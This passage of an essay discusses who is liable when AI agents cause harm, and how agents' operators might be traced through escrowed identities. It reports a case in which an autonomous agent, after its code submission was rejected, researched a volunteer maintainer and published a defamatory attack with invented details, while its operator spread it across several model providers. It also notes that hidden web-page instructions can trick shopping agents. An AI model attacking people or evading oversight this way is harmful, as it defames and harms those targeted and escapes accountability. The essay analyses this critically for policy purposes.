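A zero-knowledge proof could reveal even less. It could show that Ana's average is above 90% without showing her ratings or her other agents. The buyer then could not see whether all her bad ratings came from legal translations, or whether she earned the good ones on $1 jobs. The system must also prevent Ana from leaving out bad ratings. Anonymous Credit Tokens let a service lower the holder's balance at each use, which works for misconduct that the service notices immediately. If a customer discovers a month later that Ana's agent mistranslated a contract, the service cannot add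 the bad rating to her record unless it has kept some link to her credential.

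## Who answers for harm, and whether they can stay anonymous

Besides leaving a bad rating, a customer whose contract Ana's agent mistranslated may want the service to stop Ana from selling translations, Ana to pay for the loss, and somebody to explain how the mistake happened. Each of these requires different information. The service can bar Ana if it recognises her when she returns, even if it never knew her name. To sue Ana, the customer needs her name and an address for the court papers. Explaining the mistake requires records of what Ana asked for, what the agent read and which model it used, and Ana could supply those anonymously.

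| Response | Shutting someone out | Recovering money | Finding out what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting in person | The service can close the account | Possible if the service knows the member's name | The member acted and can explain why |
| Pooled quota | A suspended person can't return with new agents | The credential doesn't reveal whom to sue | Shows which agents share a principal |
| Agent's own identity | The service can block the agent or its operator | Possible if the operator's name is known | Shows whose software acted, but not who wanted it to |
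| Delegation token | The service can refuse the principal | Possible if the login establishes a legal name | Shows what the principal allowed, but not why the agent did it |
| Anonymous limits | The visitor's allowance shrinks or ends | Nobody knows whom to sue | The tokens leave no trail to follow |

Adler and colleagues designed personhood credentials to make exclusion possible. They concede that legal theories of liability for agents depend on the victim being able to sue the principal, and that their credential alone doesn't identify the principal. They reply that suspension still limits harm, which is true for a spammer, who needs continued access. But a swindler who takes $5,000 in a single sale may not mind being suspended, and suspension doesn't repay the victim.

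### Contracts that agents make

In the United States, people usually can't escape a contract just because software agreed to it. South and colleagues cite the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that 49 states have adopted. Under Massachusetts's version (Massachusetts General Court, *Automated transactions; contracts*), two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI shopping agents can probably bind their users to contracts.

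UETA offers some relief for mistakes, but its rules don't fit AI agents well. A person who makes an error while dealing with an electronic agent may be able to undo the result if the agent gave them no reasonable way to correct it. If Ana types 100 instead of 10 into a bakery's ordering bot, she may be able to cancel. If her own agent orders 100 cakes, she made no error and the bakery's system may have worked perfectly, so this rule probably doesn't help her. Another rule might let her avoid the order if the bakery had agreed with her to check her delegation token before each order, skipped the check, and would have stopped the order had it checked.

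South and colleagues also draw on agency law, which determines when a principal answers for a human agent. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an agent's act can bind the principal if an outsider reasonably believed the agent had permission. Suppose Ana limits her agent to $100 but, after a year of buying from the same bakery, the agent orders a $300 cake. The bakery could argue that it had no reason to doubt the order. A token that displayed the $100 limit would defeat that argument and also make it hard for Ana to disown a $40 order. South and colleagues acknowledge that courts may not apply these doctrines to AI agents in the same way.

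Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer, but lost the case because the chatbot was part of its website. The security expert Bruce Schneier would apply the same principle generally. TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents* quotes him as saying that AI agents are agents "of the person or organization that deploys them". An airline clearly deploys its own chatbot, but it is less clear who deploys an agent that a user instructs and an AI company runs.

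Lawyers also disagree about how strictly to hold principals to their agents' deals. TinyFish's *The Load Bearing Word*, a newsletter from a company that makes web agents, describes a 1999 memorandum to UETA's drafters. The memorandum proposed treating an agent's operations as the user's own acts, with defences for malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". That last defence could excuse almost anything a language model does. The legal scholars Ayres and Balkin are stricter and argue that a principal can't escape responsibility by pleading ignorance of what the system did. Their rule protects the bakery, which can't see inside Ana's agent.

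### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

Many people harmed by an agent have no contract with anyone involved. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission because the project requires a human who understands the code to be involved. The agent then researched him and published a 1,100-word attack. Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

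Shambaugh wrote that whoever had deployed the agent was responsible in theory, but that finding out whose computer it ran on was impossible in practice. The agent used OpenClaw, which anyone can install without an identity check. Shambaugh found from its public GitHub activity that it had worked for 59 hours without a break and published its attack on him eight hours in. This is good evidence that a program was acting, but it doesn't show whether anyone told it to attack.

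The operator came forward about a week later without giving a name. He described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. According to Shambaugh, the operator said he had not ordered the post or read it beforehand, and that he usually answered the agent's questions with messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down. The operator had switched between several companies' models, so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

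The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator apologised but did not explain why he kept the agent running for six days after the attack. He then deleted the machines it ran on, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026).

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. He found hints of the operator's location but kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt.

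A verified record linking the agent's account to its operator, which Wikipedia requires of its bots, would have made the most difference. With it, Shambaugh could have demanded on the first day that the operator remove the post and preserve the evidence. He could also have sued. The operator already knew about the criticism and let the agent continue, so a message alone might not have stopped him, but the prospect of being sued by name might have.

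To settle who wrote the attack, Shambaugh would have needed a log of the operator's instructions and of every change to the personality file. One way to make such a log hard to falsify is to chain its entries:

fingerprint of entry = hash(entry, previous fingerprint)

If the operator's software had sent the log's latest fingerprint to an outside organisation every hour, he couldn't have rewritten an old instruction without creating a detectable mismatch. He could still have deleted the whole log, so the organisation would also have needed an encrypted copy. A delegation token would have helped much less, because one that allowed the agent to comment on GitHub and write a blog would also have authorised the attack.

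### Dividing the blame

Knowing the operator's name would not have guaranteed Shambaugh any money. In a US defamation case, he would have had to show that the operator was at least careless. A common test of carelessness compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it can be expected to prevent:

careless if: cost of precaution < chance of harm × size of harm

Suppose reading each post before publication costs the operator $1 of his time and would catch every attack. If one post in 1,000 does $10,000 of damage, reading prevents an average of $10 of harm per post, and skipping it is careless. If only one in 100,000 does, reading prevents an average of 10 cents of harm per post, so skipping it is not careless and the victim bears the whole $10,000. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne raises this problem by asking whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate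 the risk.

Strict liability would make someone pay in both cases. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan released a draft bill in October 2026 that would hold AI developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law. The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that current law might hold nobody liable if an agent did something for which a person could be prosecuted. His objection is most convincing for offences that require intent, including those under the main hacking law, because a careless operator may still face a negligence claim.

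A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would fill part of that gap. It would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for agents' hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage, and developers if they knew or should have known that the agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). The bill wouldn't have helped Shambaugh, because the agent that insulted him didn't hack anything.

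The developer bears more of the blame when the instruction was sound and the model made the mistake. Suppose Ana asks an agent for a cake without nuts, it orders one made with almond flour, and a guest who eats it falls ill. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) lists three kinds of product defect in US law: design, manufacturing and warning defects. A manufacturing defect is hard to find when every customer gets the same model. The guest could argue that the design was defective because the agent never checked ingredients, or that the developer should have warned Ana that the agent didn't check them. If the developer had warned her clearly, she would look more careless for serving the cake without reading the label.

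Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* asks whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should bear such risks. They probably shouldn't be liable for errors they couldn't have foreseen, since the developer can test the model and spread the cost over all its customers. But the Rathbun operator chose a combative personality for his agent, ignored the results and used models from several companies, none of which saw the whole project, so he seems a better target for liability than any of them.

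When a third party's text misleads the agent, the person who planted it is most to blame but may be impossible to find. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* cites law professor Christoph Busch's warning that hidden instructions on web pages could trick agents into purchases their users didn't want. If the shop hid the text, it shouldn't keep the money. If a stranger hid it in a product review, the shop, Ana and the agent's supplier are all victims in some sense. The supplier can usually do the most to make agents resist such tricks, and Ana can limit her loss by setting a low budget. A log of what the agent read would at least distinguish an attack from an ordinary error.

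European law is moving towards making companies responsible for harm from their AI. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the facts themselves. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the court's view that the summaries are "above all an expression of Google’s business activities". Google's own system wrote and published the summaries, so the ruling doesn't settle who is responsible when a customer directs a company's agent.

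EU countries also have until 9 December 2026 to implement a directive that treats software as a product and makes its producer strictly liable for defects, according to *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined*. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data. The guest who ate the cake might therefore have a claim against the agent's developer, but someone in Shambaugh's position probably would not.

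### Keeping a name in escrow

The trusted intermediary that Chan and colleagues suggest, which would hold an operator's name until it was needed, is a form of escrow. With such an arrangement, GitHub might admit an agent like this:

1. An identity provider checks the operator's passport or bank login.
2. It encrypts the name and attaches it to a pseudonym for the agent.
3. GitHub stores the encrypted name but can't read it.
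4. Someone whom the agent has harmed takes evidence to a court.
5. If the court agrees, whoever holds the key decrypts that one name.

Much depends on who holds the key that reveals the person behind an agent. An AI company may already know its customer, but it could be a defendant in the same case and so have its own reasons to reveal or protect the name. A login provider such as Google is convenient, but it may already see which services a person's agents visit. A government could use the key to identify its critics.

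Cryptographers can split the key so that, for example, three of five organisations must cooperate to reveal a name. If each organisation has a 5% chance of being hacked or corrupted in a given year, the risk to the names falls from 5% with a single holder to about 0.12%, assuming the failures are independent. A government that can give orders to all five, or a flaw in software they share, removes most of the benefit. Spreading the organisations across several countries helps, although a victim may then wait months for an answer.

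Opening the escrow may also identify the wrong person, such as a stranger who rented out their credential to a scalper or fraudster for $10. An operator who runs an open model at home can avoid registration unless websites turn away unregistered agents, which websites often can't recognise. Shambaugh wants the law to require platforms to enforce ownership rules. This would catch careless operators more often than determined ones.

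Escrow also conflicts with the untraceability that defines a personhood credential, because an escrowed name is useful only if somebody can trace it. Adler and colleagues warn that a government may compel a service to hand over its records. A service could use both systems for different purposes, but adding escrow to a personhood credential would break the credential's original promise of privacy.

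Insurance could sometimes compensate victims without revealing the operator's name. A service might admit only agents whose operators are insured, and the insurer, which would know the operator's identity, would pay valid claims. This suits accidents such as the mistranslated contract. But insurers usually refuse to cover deliberate harm, and a victim of harassment may want the attacker to stop more than they want money.

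### What anonymous speakers stand to lose

Adler and colleagues cite *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission*, a 1995 case about unsigned campaign leaflets, in which the US Supreme Court called anonymous speech "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent". They add that people need to be anonymous and also to believe that they are. A nurse who wants to report unsafe conditions at her hospital may keep quiet if a sealed record contains her name, even if it will almost certainly stay sealed. In a country whose courts obey the government, requiring a court order to open the record gives her little protection.

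Shambaugh supports traceability because he thinks reputation keeps people honest only if others know whom to hold responsible. He compares the attack on him with an error by the news site Ars Technica, which published quotations that AI had fabricated and attributed to him. The site admitted the mistake, the reporter apologised, and readers knew whom to criticise. Nobody could put the same pressure on MJ Rathbun's operator. Untraceable abuse may also lead its targets to stop speaking in public. Yet Shambaugh invited the operator to contact him anonymously, because he wanted to know which model and instructions had produced the attack.

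Conditions on revealing a name held in escrow can protect critics from people who want to unmask them. American courts already set such conditions when someone sues an unknown author. In *Dendrite v. Doe*, a 2001 case, a New Jersey court required the plaintiff to try to notify the author, identify the exact statements and produce evidence for the claim. The court would then weigh the strength of the case against the author's right to speak anonymously. An escrow system could adopt the same test, which would keep a company from using a weak lawsuit to learn who had criticised it.

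A rule that applied only to agents would not affect people who write for themselves, but the nurse might use an agent to translate her report or disguise her writing style. Escrow is easier to justify where an agent spends money or changes other people's software. Matplotlib has about 130 million downloads a month, so a malicious change could do great damage. GitHub could reasonably require a sealed name from anyone whose agent submits code, which would have made MJ Rathbun's operator traceable. But GitHub would have collected that name to protect software, and opening it over a blog post is the kind of expansion that defenders of anonymous speech fear.
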